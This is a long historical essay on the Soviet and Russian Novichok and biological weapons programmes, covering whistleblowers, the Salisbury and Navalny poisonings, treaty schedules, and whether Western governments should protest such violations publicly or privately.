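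| From late 1997 | Declared about 40,000 tons of other agents and no Novichok | A violation, if it kept any Novichok as a weapon |

The 1989 memorandum is hard to judge because the exchange had two phases. Waller complained in December 1993 that Kuntsevich's office had still not given Washington the required lists of compounds under development. According to NTI, the second, more detailed phase began only in April 1994. Leitenberg reports that in bilateral talks that year, Russia admitted to the Americans that it had developed Novichok and called the work legitimate. This was a fair legal argument for the years before 1993, though Russia made it after two decades of secrecy.

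The last row of the table depends on the general purpose criterion. Article II of the CWC counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose. This applies whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's schedules, and even to chemicals not yet invented. Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons from the day the treaty took effect for Russia, although they were not added to the schedules until 2020. A state may keep small amounts for work on protection, but Russia never relied on this exception because it denied having the agents.

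The criterion determines what the treaty bans, but it does little to help inspectors find banned chemicals. Inspectors look for listed chemicals, using instruments and reference data to identify them.

A Russian murder case shows how a law that relies only on a list of poisons can miss a new one. Prosecutors said Leonid Rink, who headed a laboratory at Shikhany, had made the poison that killed the banker Ivan Kivelidi in 1995. A local security officer testified in 2001 that he had found traces of the work in Rink's office in 1996, but that his superiors told him they could not prosecute because the substance was new and therefore not on the official list of poisons. Mirzayanov thought the formula in the case file was for a Novichok, though at least one other chemist noticed that it differed from those Mirzayanov had described.

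### The article in Moscow News

Mirzayanov, who exposed the programme, had earlier helped to conceal it. He worked at GosNIIOKhT in Moscow from 1965 until January 1992, and his last post was head of the department for counteraction against foreign technical intelligence, according to *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025). He checked whether traces of the new agents were escaping into the air and water, where foreigners might have detected them.

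He first wrote about it in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, and soon lost his job. On 16 September 1992 he and Lev Fedorov, a chemist worried about pollution, published a longer article in *Moscow News*. Negotiators in Geneva had agreed on the text of the CWC less than two weeks earlier. According to Green Left's *Secret trial of Russian scientist*, the article contained no formulas and caused little excitement among Western experts.

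Russian security officers took it more seriously. They arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October and held him for 11 days. He was charged with revealing state secrets, but chemical weapons were not on the official list of secrets. In March 1993 Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a secret decree that added them retroactively. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had believed the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, urged the government to drop the case, saying that people would otherwise have to conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth.

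A letter in the case file is better evidence that the research was real. On 29 April 1993, three months after Russia signed the CWC, the Chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, complained to investigators that Mirzayanov had revealed the results of Russian weapons research and given "details that are not provided to other countries, in future declarations". Kolesnikov may have meant that the military planned to leave the agents out of its declarations, or only that the treaty did not require such detail. On either reading, he was complaining about the disclosure of real research.

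Mirzayanov's trial opened behind closed doors in January 1994, and the judges jailed him again when he refused to take part. The American and German governments pressed Russia to end the trial. Russian authorities had interrogated Will Englund, an American reporter who had interviewed Mirzayanov. Englund's interpreter gave them a pretext to drop the case when he said that the official record of the interrogation, which he had signed, was inaccurate. Mirzayanov was released, and prosecutors dropped all charges on 11 March.

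### How far other witnesses and the courts support him

Uglev came forward in early 1993 with an article in the magazine *Novoe Vremya*, protected for a time by his immunity as a local councillor. He is a valuable witness because he made the compounds, whereas Mirzayanov only monitored them. His testimony is also valuable because the two men evidently did not coordinate their accounts, which differ on the binary version and on quantities.

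A leak during a test in 1987 poisoned Andrei Zheleznyakov, a chemist at the Moscow institute. Waller, drawing on *Novoe Vremya*, writes that managers were hurrying to finish in time to compete for that year's Lenin Prize. The KGB told the hospital that he had eaten a bad sausage and made the doctors sign a secrecy pledge. Zheleznyakov kept quiet for five years in return for a pension, spoke out in support of Mirzayanov in late 1992, and died the following July.

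The court records support less than Proekt suggests. Vladimir Petrenko, an army lieutenant, inhaled a toxic substance in an experiment at Shikhany in 1982 and later sued for damage to his health. Russia's Supreme Court accepted that the experiment had taken place but ruled that it had not harmed him. In a statement in the file, an army doctor recorded changes in an enzyme in Petrenko's blood, of the kind that nerve agents cause, and said that other servicemen took part. None of this identifies the substance, though Uglev thinks it may have been a Novichok.

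The file that prosecutors compiled to punish Mirzayanov for revealing Foliant is stronger evidence. Proekt found documents in it showing that the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had approved the programme in several directives.

### Why Western governments said little

The two explanations of why the negotiators left Novichok off the original schedules are hard to reconcile. Leitenberg says that information arrived only in October 1992, when the text was complete, and that nobody discussed reopening it. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, write that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but chose not to raise them, because they did not want to expose their intelligence sources or advertise a new class of poison to other states and terrorists. Perhaps intelligence agencies knew something they did not share with the diplomats in Geneva.

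The second worry was reasonable, because a schedule has to identify its chemicals and adding Novichok would have meant publishing the formulas. Western governments could still have challenged Russia in public without revealing any chemistry. They did defend Mirzayanov. The American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Pickering, said it was strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity contrary to a treaty obligation. His statement came close to confirming the story, but he overstated the law, since Russia had not yet ratified the CWC.

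Waller offers a harsher explanation in *The chemical weapons coverup*. He argues that the facts were inconvenient for an American administration that wanted the treaty. He points out that a leaked Pentagon report on the subject was classified only "secret", too low a level to suggest that it protected valuable sources. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since officials can have sources to protect without using the highest classification. Mirzayanov himself did not think that his revelations were a reason to reject the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mirzayanov Expresses Strong Support*, he told Senator Richard Lugar that he had been "the favorite Russian of many critics of the Convention" until he came out in favour of it. He had come to think it the best way to get at covert programmes.

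The silence is harder to justify after 2008, when Mirzayanov published the formulas in a book. The following April, American diplomats were preparing for a London meeting of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. In *Australia Group* (2009), the US State Department told them to avoid any substantive discussion of the book. If others brought it up, the diplomats were to report this to Washington, claim to be unfamiliar with it, and suggest that the matter was "best left to experts in capitals".

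Anyone could buy the book by then, so refusing to discuss it did not keep the formulas secret. Silence did avoid confirming that the formulas were correct, which would have helped someone trying to make the agents. But it also left Novichok off the schedules for another decade, and Russia faced no public consequences for leaving it out of its declaration. In 2011 the State Department reported only that it could not establish whether Russia had declared everything it should have.

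### Certified destruction, then Salisbury

On 27 September 2017 Russia announced that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, accepted this. The destruction programme cost about $10 billion, of which other countries paid roughly a fifth. Inspectors had verified the destruction of some 40,000 tons, but they could not certify anything about weapons Russia had never declared.

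On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer convicted of treason and later released to Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Both survived. On 30 June Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle, and she died on 8 July. British scientists found the same Novichok agent in both cases. The OPCW collected its own samples, and laboratories in other countries confirmed the result.

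Chemical analysis identified the agent but not who had made it. Anthony Hughes, the retired Supreme Court judge who led the public inquiry into Sturgess's death, reported in December 2025 that he was "sure" the Russian state had made it. He was also sure that Russia's declaration under the CWC was incomplete, and that Russia had possessed Novichok agents from 1997 until at least 2018. Hughes relied partly on the purity of the samples, which would be very hard to achieve without a state's facilities, and partly on intelligence that he heard in secret and outsiders cannot check. He also found the Russian whistleblowers credible. According to DW, he concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal.

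Russia denies all of this. In April 2018 its ambassador to the OPCW said that Moscow had never worked on this type of poison. TASS reported the Defence Ministry as saying that the word Novichok became widely known through a 1995 American report, and that the formulas first appeared in a 2007 American handbook. But one of the three contributors to that report, *Chemical Weapons Disarmament in Russia* (Smithson, Mirzayanov and Lajoie, 1995), was Mirzayanov, whom Russia had prosecuted for disclosing the programme. He had also used the name in a 1992 newspaper interview. The denials also contradict one another, since officials have said that such research ended in the late 1980s, and in 1994 they told the Americans that it had been legitimate.

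### Adding Novichok to the lists

The Salisbury attack ended Western reluctance to put the agents on the schedules. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them. Russia responded with a proposal that covered some of the same agents, another Novichok that the Western proposal had omitted, and chemicals that the United States had once studied as weapons. Since Mirzayanov's book was public, this did not prove that Russia had made any of the agents, but it was odd given that the Russian government called the whole group a foreign invention.

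Russia blocked the Western proposal in April 2019. It then dropped the most disputed part of its own, and in November the members adopted both by consensus. The additions, the first changes ever made to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020. States now had to declare any facility that handled the listed agents, unless they had already dismantled it. Russia had announced in April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished in time, it would never have to declare the site.

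The new lists were out of date within three months. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German military scientists identified the poison as a Novichok agent, and in October the OPCW reported that it resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. The general purpose criterion still covered it. Russia denied poisoning Navalny.

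Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024. In February 2026 his associates, citing European laboratories, said his death was caused by epibatidine, a frog toxin unrelated to Novichok, according to Radio Svoboda's *Британія запровадила санкції проти російських розробників хімічних отрут*. In July Britain imposed sanctions on Russian scientists it linked to chemical attacks, according to Euronews' *Лондон ввёл санкции против российских учёных, причастных к химатакам* (2026).

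Russia is still a member of the CWC and now makes accusations under it. On 25 November 2026 one of its diplomats in The Hague said Moscow was discussing a visit by OPCW experts to investigate what it calls Ukraine's use of toxic chemicals. Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026) reports that Russia has asked for technical assistance under the treaty, as Britain did after Salisbury.

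## Public accusation or private protest: how Western governments responded

Western governments said almost nothing in public about Novichok for years. A government that catches another cheating can also accuse it openly, or protest in private through a démarche, a formal diplomatic message that ambassadors usually deliver. Washington and London tried both over Soviet biological weapons. They were most vocal in public in the early 1980s, when their evidence was poor, and said much less in 1990, after a defector had given them the best evidence they ever had.

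A government that publicly accuses another must convince people who cannot read its secret files. Aerial photographs can do this and reveal little, because the accused already knows about the aircraft and satellites. A spy's report may convince nobody unless the government identifies its source, which could get the spy killed. If the government withholds its best evidence, outsiders will test whatever it does publish, and mistakes over details can discredit a true accusation. An accusation may also weaken a foreign leader whose cooperation the accuser needs.

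A private protest avoids most of these dangers, but it gives the violator time to remove evidence and leaves legislators and the other treaty members uninformed. If the violator denies everything, the accuser must either take further action or let the violation continue.

### Sverdlovsk: a private question that lasted a day

By early 1980 American analysts believed that anthrax had escaped from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk the year before. On 17 March the American ambassador in Moscow privately asked for an explanation. The State Department confirmed the request to reporters the next day, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention were in Geneva for their first review of the treaty. Soviet officials replied on 20 March that people had fallen ill from eating bad meat. The conference closed a day later with a declaration that contained no accusations.

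Moscow would probably have lied even if the question had stayed private. According to the University of Maryland slides, the United States made six or seven démarches on Sverdlovsk under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet Foreign Ministry responded by accusing the Americans of harming the convention or destroying détente.

Carter seems to have had few ways left to press Moscow after the accident, although Mangold and Gilmore (1998) maintain in the television documentary *Plague War* that Washington missed an important chance to do so. He had already responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan with a grain embargo and had asked the Senate to put off the SALT treaty. A complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. He could have published the intelligence, but much of it came from émigrés and was wrong in its details.

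### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's Secretary of State, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had been reporting that people and animals fell ill after aircraft released yellow clouds or droplets. The US government concluded that Laotian and Vietnamese forces were spraying mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce, with Soviet help. In 1982 it said such attacks, along with others in Cambodia and Afghanistan, had killed more than 10,000 people. It was in effect accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale.

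Haig's physical evidence was a piece of a Cambodian plant in which an American university laboratory had found the toxins. Other chemists could not confirm the result. The US Army's own laboratory tested many more samples without success, and British government scientists found no toxin in theirs. The moulds that produce these toxins also grow on stored food, so even a genuine trace in a refugee's blood might have come from a meal.

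The yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed it in deliberately. Matthew Meselson, who later investigated Sverdlovsk, and Thomas Seeley, an expert on bees, thought the spots were probably the droppings of wild honeybees, because the pollen grains looked digested. In 1984 they went to Thailand and saw bees release showers of yellow droppings over a wide area. When American officials interviewed refugees again, they found that much of the earlier testimony was hearsay or did not hold up.

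None of this rules out a chemical attack of some kind on the Hmong, many of whom certainly fell ill and died. But investigators never found a munition that contained the toxins. The University of Maryland slides, which draw on interviews with people from the Soviet programme, state that the programme never produced mycotoxins. The US government has not withdrawn the charge.

The loss of credibility also affected accusations that were true. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview for American television, Davis, a physician who worked on biological weapons for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, recalls that by the mid to late 1980s he and his colleagues were sure that the Soviet Union had a large offensive programme. But academics had cast doubt on the reports from Sverdlovsk and South-East Asia, and the analysts had to persuade sceptical listeners. The Defense Intelligence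 Agency was right about the programme when it publicly accused Moscow in its 1986 booklet, but the US government was still defending the yellow rain story.

### The defector from Leningrad

Vladimir Pasechnik was 38 when the authorities offered him his own institute in Leningrad in 1975. In his first interview with a British journalist (Urban, 1993, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*), he said he had worked out the institute's purpose from top-secret papers, and that its projects included a strain of plague meant to resist antibiotics. He felt "disgust" and wanted to help stop the programme, so he defected during a business trip to Britain in October 1989. Like other Biopreparat scientists, he said he had not known about the Biological Weapons Convention at the time.

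Davis was one of the officials who debriefed Pasechnik. The first message about Pasechnik had dismayed him because it pointed to a strategic programme, one that could decide a war by attacking civilian populations. Until then, he says, British intelligence had known "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail about the weapons. The debriefing took months, and the British shared the results with the Americans from early on.

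Pasechnik was a far better witness than the émigrés of 1980 because he had run part of the programme. But he was only one man, and both governments remembered the ridicule of the previous decade. Davis says that a government has to be very sure of its case before it publicly criticises another.

### From Malta to the démarche of 14 May 1990

President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after the defection, and did not mention biological weapons. The Berlin Wall had fallen on 9 November, and Hoffman notes that the two men had to deal with Germany's future and Gorbachev's waning power at home. The debriefing was also unfinished, so Bush could not yet have supported such a grave charge in detail.

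That reason was no longer persuasive by the spring. Davis recalls that Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British Prime Minister, had authorised a protest by April. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint démarche in Moscow to Alexander Bessmertnykh, the First Deputy Foreign Minister, who took detailed notes. The ambassadors said they had information that the Soviet Union was running a large, secret biological weapons programme.

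Leitenberg told Congress that the démarche came in mid-March, but the documents support a date in May. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the defence industries, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme on 15 May, at Gorbachev's request.

London and Washington promised discretion from the start. According to the University of Maryland slides, they told Moscow they wanted no public discussion and hoped to settle the matter quietly. Davis says this policy came from the top of both governments. They hoped Soviet officials would find it easier to tell the truth if nobody condemned them publicly for it. But Moscow also learned from this promise that it could lie without immediate consequences.

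### Baker, Bush and Thatcher raise it in person

James Baker, the American Secretary of State, was in Moscow that week for arms control talks. On 17 May Shevardnadze took him sightseeing to Zagorsk, a town with a famous monastery and one of the Defence Ministry's biological institutes. Only two interpreters rode in the car with them. Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check.

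Baker believed Shevardnadze. In a later interview, Frontline's *James Baker*, he said that he had always found Shevardnadze trustworthy and thought that the Soviet military and intelligence services had kept him in the dark. This was a reasonable guess about a Soviet diplomat, but it was wrong, because Zaikov had addressed his letter of 15 May to Shevardnadze as well as Gorbachev, and the Foreign Ministry had circulated its own draft on biological weapons in January. Baker chose a private setting because the subject was so sensitive, and then relied on his personal trust in Shevardnadze.

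Bush discussed the matter alone with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In such talks, according to the University of Maryland slides, Gorbachev said that he didn't know but would find out, then denied the accusation and added that he had heard the Americans had biological weapons themselves. Bush apparently kept saying that he was not sure, and found it too hard to present the CIA's ten-page summary in person. This account comes from Soviet documents and Gorbachev's book, so it may be unfair to Bush. If it is accurate, Bush turned the firm accusation that the ambassadors had brought to Moscow into a query.

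Thatcher flew to the Soviet Union on 7 June. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016) lists the papers her officials prepared. On 1 June the Foreign Office sent her two pages headed "Biological Weapons", with background and suggested lines to take. On 6 June her private secretary, Charles Powell, included biological weapons in his three-page briefing for the meeting with Gorbachev.

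The British record of that meeting runs to 19 pages, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation lists 15 subjects for it. Biological weapons come eighth, after Germany, the forces in Europe and Lithuania, and before the British embassy residence and a royal visit. One of the two leaders therefore raised the subject, but as one item in a long conversation. Thatcher's public statement to the press on 8 June, summarised in Learning on Screen's *Thatcher in USSR on defence, NATO and German role* (1990), instead aimed to calm Soviet fears about a united Germany in NATO.

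### The reply at Irkutsk

In Paris in July, Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper on the programme. They were due to meet in Irkutsk, Siberia, on 1 August, and officials gathered twice in Zaikov's office to decide what Shevardnadze should say. Their draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), held in the Meselson Archive, states, "We have no biological weapons," and adds that "at present" no activity in the country breached the convention.

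They added a sentence to the final talking points in which Shevardnadze was to say that the leadership had looked into the matter, taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. A government that had always kept the treaty would hardly have needed to do this, so the sentence is close to an admission that something had been wrong. It also meant that Moscow could later describe any awkward discovery as a problem it had already fixed.

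Shevardnadze also offered to let American officials visit any biological facility named in their memo, and to let American scientists work there before the end of the year. He said Moscow would consider a law to punish anyone who broke the convention. Moscow also proposed a bilateral agreement on openness, and joint research on defences against biological weapons.

Baker remembered the exchange differently. He recalled that Shevardnadze later said he was distressed or embarrassed to learn of some forbidden activity, that it would now stop, and that the Americans could inspect the facilities. The offer of visits matches the documents, but the admission does not. Baker was vague about the dates and may have been mixing in what Boris Yeltsin told him in early 1992, when Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had broken the convention.

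Shevardnadze later wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here". He added that lying is always unproductive.

### Why the two governments kept quiet

Germany was the most pressing reason. The Soviet Union still had several hundred thousand troops in East Germany, and it had legal rights there as one of the victors of 1945. A united Germany could not join NATO peacefully without Gorbachev's consent, and he did not settle the matter with the West German government until July. The treaty followed on 12 September.

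Silence protected Bush's own arms control policy as well as Gorbachev. Negotiators were working on limits to long-range nuclear weapons and on a treaty that would remove tens of thousands of tanks from Europe. On 1 June Bush and Gorbachev had also signed a chemical weapons accord that allowed each country to check on site that the other was destroying its stocks (Zagaris, 1990, *US.-Soviet Union Reach Agreement on Chemical Arms*). If Washington had announced that Moscow was cheating on the biological treaty, American senators who distrusted arms control would have had a strong argument against ratifying any of these agreements.

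The British and American governments also wanted Gorbachev to stay in power. On 6 June, the day Powell finished his briefing, the office of the Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, sent Downing Street a letter headed "Support for Mr Gorbachev". The catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (UK/Soviet relations)* (2018) says the letter proposed changing foreign policy to accommodate Gorbachev's declining influence. The British government has withheld its file on biological and chemical weapons policy for 1989 to 1991, so it is not known how ministers weighed that aim against the weapons programme.

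A further reason appeared the day after the meeting in Irkutsk, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Washington now needed Soviet votes in the Security Council.

Protecting sources is usually the best argument for silence, but it was a weak one in this case. Pasechnik was safe in Britain, and the Soviet authorities knew that he had left and what he had worked on. The Americans even repeatedly gave Moscow versions of a CIA summary based on his debriefing. Publicity could still have endangered other sources or shown Moscow which parts of the programme he had not known about, but the summaries carried the same risks.

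Compared with all this, the biological programme was a danger that might never materialise. In the summer of 1990, nobody thought the Soviet Union was about to use the weapons. It made sense to put Germany first for a few months, but that does not justify continuing the quiet approach for another year after the German treaty, when it was plainly producing denials.

### What the quiet approach achieved

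Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Bush, Thatcher, their foreign ministers, ambassadors or other senior officials unsuccessfully pressed Soviet leaders to close the biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union did begin to destroy its stocks, but apparently in late 1989, before these protests began and under plans dating from 1986.

Private protests got foreign experts into four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. No outsider had inspected these sites before, and a public quarrel might well have kept them closed. Davis, who was on the team, thinks his hosts had removed anything incriminating well in advance.

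Davis (2014) says in *The Elephant in the Room*, a statement to Congress, that at their first meeting with the Americans and British, in London in 1990, Soviet negotiators persuaded the State Department to make the visits reciprocal, so that Soviet experts would also inspect American and British facilities. According to the University of Maryland slides, the British opposed this. The concession looked harmless to governments that had no weapons to hide, but it turned a violator and its accusers into equal parties to a dispute. In Davis's view, it led to deadlock later in the decade, when Moscow asked for access that it knew Washington would refuse.

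### Did silence teach Moscow that it could cheat?

Davis took part in the quiet policy and defends its good faith. But he complains that once the talks had failed, the governments stopped mentioning the problem, and most people came to believe that Russia had confessed and destroyed everything. Officials then had little reason to raise an issue that everybody else thought was settled, especially while relations were improving.

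Critics can also point out that Gorbachev accepted inspectors at missile bases and deep cuts in the army's tanks, over his generals' objections, because Western governments would not sign treaties without them. Those governments never made anything important depend on the biological programme. Gorbachev got summits, treaties and promises of economic help while denying that the programme existed. Soviet generals could reasonably have concluded that the West would tolerate the violation.

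The argument for private protest is that public exposure might have brought down the only people in Moscow who were likely to end the programme. During 1990 Gorbachev was losing control of the Baltic republics and the economy, and by the end of the year he had turned to the KGB and the military for support. In August 1991 Dmitri Yazov, the Defence Minister who had blocked the Foreign Ministry's cautious draft, joined an attempted coup against Gorbachev. A scandal in 1990 could have helped men like Yazov argue that openness had only humiliated the country.

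A public accusation could have hurt the Soviet military as well as Gorbachev, since the biological programme was largely the military's. The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar suggests that Gorbachev could have survived one. American officials denounced the radar for years, and the Soviet government finally blamed it on earlier leaders and came out looking more honest. But Gorbachev was stronger then, and construction had begun before he took power. By 1990 the biological programme had been running under him for five years, so he could not have blamed it all on Brezhnev. The fear of weakening him was sincere and had some basis, but it was also convenient for governments that wanted other things from him.

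### When each course worked

The table compares the main cases, including Cuba and Krasnoyarsk.

| Charge | How governments made it | Evidence they could show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Cuba, 1962 | A public speech by the President | Aerial photographs | Moscow agreed within a week to remove them |
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1980 | A private question, public a day later | Mostly second-hand reports | Moscow denied it until 1992 |
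| Yellow rain, 1981 | A public speech by the Secretary of State | A plant sample and refugees' accounts | Moscow denied it, and other scientists discredited the charge |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, from 1984 | Public reports and hard bargaining | A building visible from orbit | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 |
| Biopreparat, 1990 to 1991 | Private protests | A defector's account | Moscow denied it, but admitted visitors to four sites |

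Public accusation succeeded when outsiders could check the evidence and the accuser demanded something specific, such as the removal of missiles or the demolition of a radar. It also helped that Washington backed its demands with penalties. It blockaded Cuba, and it said it would not conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. The yellow rain charge had neither good evidence nor a clear demand. Because Haig had made it in a speech, his government could not easily back down when the chemical evidence proved weak. A private inquiry would have left it free to drop the matter.

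A private protest makes sense when the evidence is strong but hard to publish, and when the leader can fix the problem if he is spared disgrace. In May 1990 London and Washington had good reason to think both conditions held. By the time of the August denial, they had much less reason to think Gorbachev met the second. They could then have privately set him a deadline and warned that if he missed it, they would publish the evidence or withhold economic help. Years later Baker said that Washington should push very hard over such cheating and reconsider its financial support, though he was talking about Yeltsin's Russia.

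On 24 August 1992 Hurd and Lawrence Eagleburger, who had taken over from Baker, wrote privately to the Russian Foreign Minister, Andrei Kozyrev, that parts of the programme were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge and that the issue could undermine confidence in their relations with Russia. Within weeks Russia signed an agreement to allow inspections. By then Yeltsin had publicly admitted the programme and badly needed Western help, so the letter met far less resistance than the démarche had. Urban obtained a copy of the letter and published extracts the following January.

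## What Gorbachev and Yeltsin knew and controlled

In 1990 Britain and the United States kept their protests about the Soviet biological weapons programme private, partly because they hoped Gorbachev would end it if nobody humiliated him. In 1992 they hoped the same of Yeltsin. Both times they were relying on the leader to know about the programme and to have enough control over it to close it.

### "Special problems", 1986 to 1989

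Party papers from these years refer to biological weapons as "special problems". Leitenberg used papers that came to light in 2006, and was surprised to find the Politburo discussing these weapons as early as November 1986, in expectation of inspections under a chemical weapons treaty. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Politburo set an 18-month timetable, ending in mid-1988, for destroying the stocks and the machinery that filled bombs. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat kept winning extensions, the last into 1990.

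The timetable did not cover advanced research. Production also continued, and officials expected it to last until mid-1991. A government that meant to obey the Biological Weapons Convention would hardly have kept making agents while it destroyed its stocks. The plan makes more sense as preparation for inspectors. Officials could have explained a fermenter as part of a vaccine plant, but they could not have passed off a machine for filling bomblets as medical equipment. Destroying the weapons would still have reduced the immediate danger, but the standby plants could have replaced them within a year.

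Biopreparat's managers were still promoting the programme after the original deadline had passed. On 27 July 1989 Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told a Politburo commission that biological weapons were the poor man's atom bomb. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2011), a set of lecture slides, reproduces the figures Vitaly Katayev wrote down at the meeting. The costs, apparently for achieving the same effect, were $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $60 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons.

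It is less certain how much of this Gorbachev knew. As leader of the Politburo, he almost certainly knew that the country had biological weapons to destroy. A joint decree of the party and government had also directed the work in 1985, the year he became General Secretary. But he could have approved the destruction of some stocks without learning that forty or more institutes and factories were behind them. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear until May 1990.

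### Three pages from Zaikov

Gorbachev does not appear in Hoffman's account of the quarrel over the Foreign Ministry's draft of January 1990, although the quarrel was about openness, his best-known policy. Perhaps nobody consulted him. The ministry retreated quickly, which suggests that it did not expect him to take its side.

On 15 May, the day after the joint démarche, Zaikov answered Gorbachev's request for an explanation with a three-page letter. It admitted that by 1985, ten years after the convention came into force, the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them". A recipe was an agent prepared for use as a weapon. After reading this, Gorbachev could not honestly say that his country had never had an offensive programme.

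The letter was also misleading. Hoffman calls its account of the programme very selective, and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. The University of Maryland slides mention some disinformation in the letter and its false claim that the United States was doing the same work. Zaikov may have believed that claim, since the KGB had been repeating it for years. He also had a personal reason to be selective, because he was responsible for the defence industries and a full account would have included the missed deadlines.

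Three weeks later, on 8 June, Thatcher told Gorbachev that Britain had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. He answered, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction." On 15 March 1991 Baker told him the programme was colossal. Although foreign experts had by then visited four of its sites, Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. Baker said he did not think so.

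### How much he knew

Leitenberg told Congress that the Politburo papers show with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal offensive programme and repeatedly denied it. Hoffman is more cautious, but the two disagree less than their language suggests. The denials Leitenberg means, to Bush, Thatcher and Baker, all came after Zaikov's letter. In the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a 2009 talk, Hoffman also says that Gorbachev certainly knew many of the details by then.

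The accounts differ on what happened from 1986 to 1990. The discussions of November 1986 support Leitenberg on the main point, that Gorbachev knew the Soviet Union had weapons it should not have had. They do not show that he knew how large the programme was, or that he knew scientists were still developing new agents.

In his slides, Leitenberg names Gorbachev as one of only four people who "know everything", with Yazov, Zaikov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. He also writes that the KGB controlled all the information that reached Gorbachev and that the Defence Ministry lied to him. Both can be true if "everything" describes what Gorbachev was entitled to know. As General Secretary, he had the right to ask about any secret, but he depended on the people keeping it for an answer.

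Urban reported in 1993 that Biopreparat had employed 25,000 people and spent 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. He found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had never demanded an explanation after so many Western protests. The Zaikov letter, which became public later, shows that Gorbachev did demand one. The answer he got was dishonest, but it contained enough of the truth to make his denials false.

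### Whether he could have stopped it

Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the programme down but never did. The repeated extensions make this plausible, but the aide was defending his former employer. The leadership's timetable had also never included a complete shutdown, so any such promise would have gone beyond what the Politburo had ordered.

Hoffman lists several other possible explanations. The programme's managers may have been too entrenched for Gorbachev to take on, or he may have cared more about nuclear weapons. The military may have wanted a strategic reserve. Gorbachev may have wanted a counter to Reagan's missile defence plan, or feared that admitting to the programme would damage his reputation. Hoffman does not choose between these explanations and still calls the matter a puzzle.

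Lack of power is a poor explanation for the early years. Hoffman recounts in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Gorbachev rejected a vast plan for a Soviet missile defence in space within months of taking office. He later made the generals accept the loss of some 40,000 tanks, the basis of Soviet military strength in Europe. With that much power, he could probably have sent someone he trusted to find out why an 18-month job was taking three years.

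The explanation fits much better for 1990 and 1991, when Gorbachev was losing control of the country and Yeltsin was challenging him. By the spring of 1991 officials expected food to run out. Gorbachev now relied on the KGB and the army, the institutions he would have had to confront.

By then an admission would also have damaged him far more. His government had been sending the United Nations false declarations since 1987, and he had personally misled Bush and Thatcher. He probably put off dealing with the problem while he was strong because other weapons seemed more urgent, and by the time the West forced him to face it, he was weak and implicated in the deception.

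### Yeltsin, from Sverdlovsk to the decree

Yeltsin was the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region when anthrax escaped there in 1979. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020) reports that the local party boss was apparently told about a leak of hazardous material from the plant. He then ordered the clean-up, which stirred the spores up again. If this was Yeltsin and not a city official, he knew almost at once that the story about tainted meat was false. He may still have known nothing about a national weapons programme, because the laboratory answered to the Defence Ministry and not to him.

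By the end of 1991 Yeltsin certainly knew about the programme. American officials had given the CIA's summary to his Foreign Minister, Andrei Kozyrev, and one of Yeltsin's deputies had sent him a good report. Kalinin and General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who later denied the Sverdlovsk accident, then advised Yeltsin to continue the work, which they could hardly have done without acknowledging that it existed.

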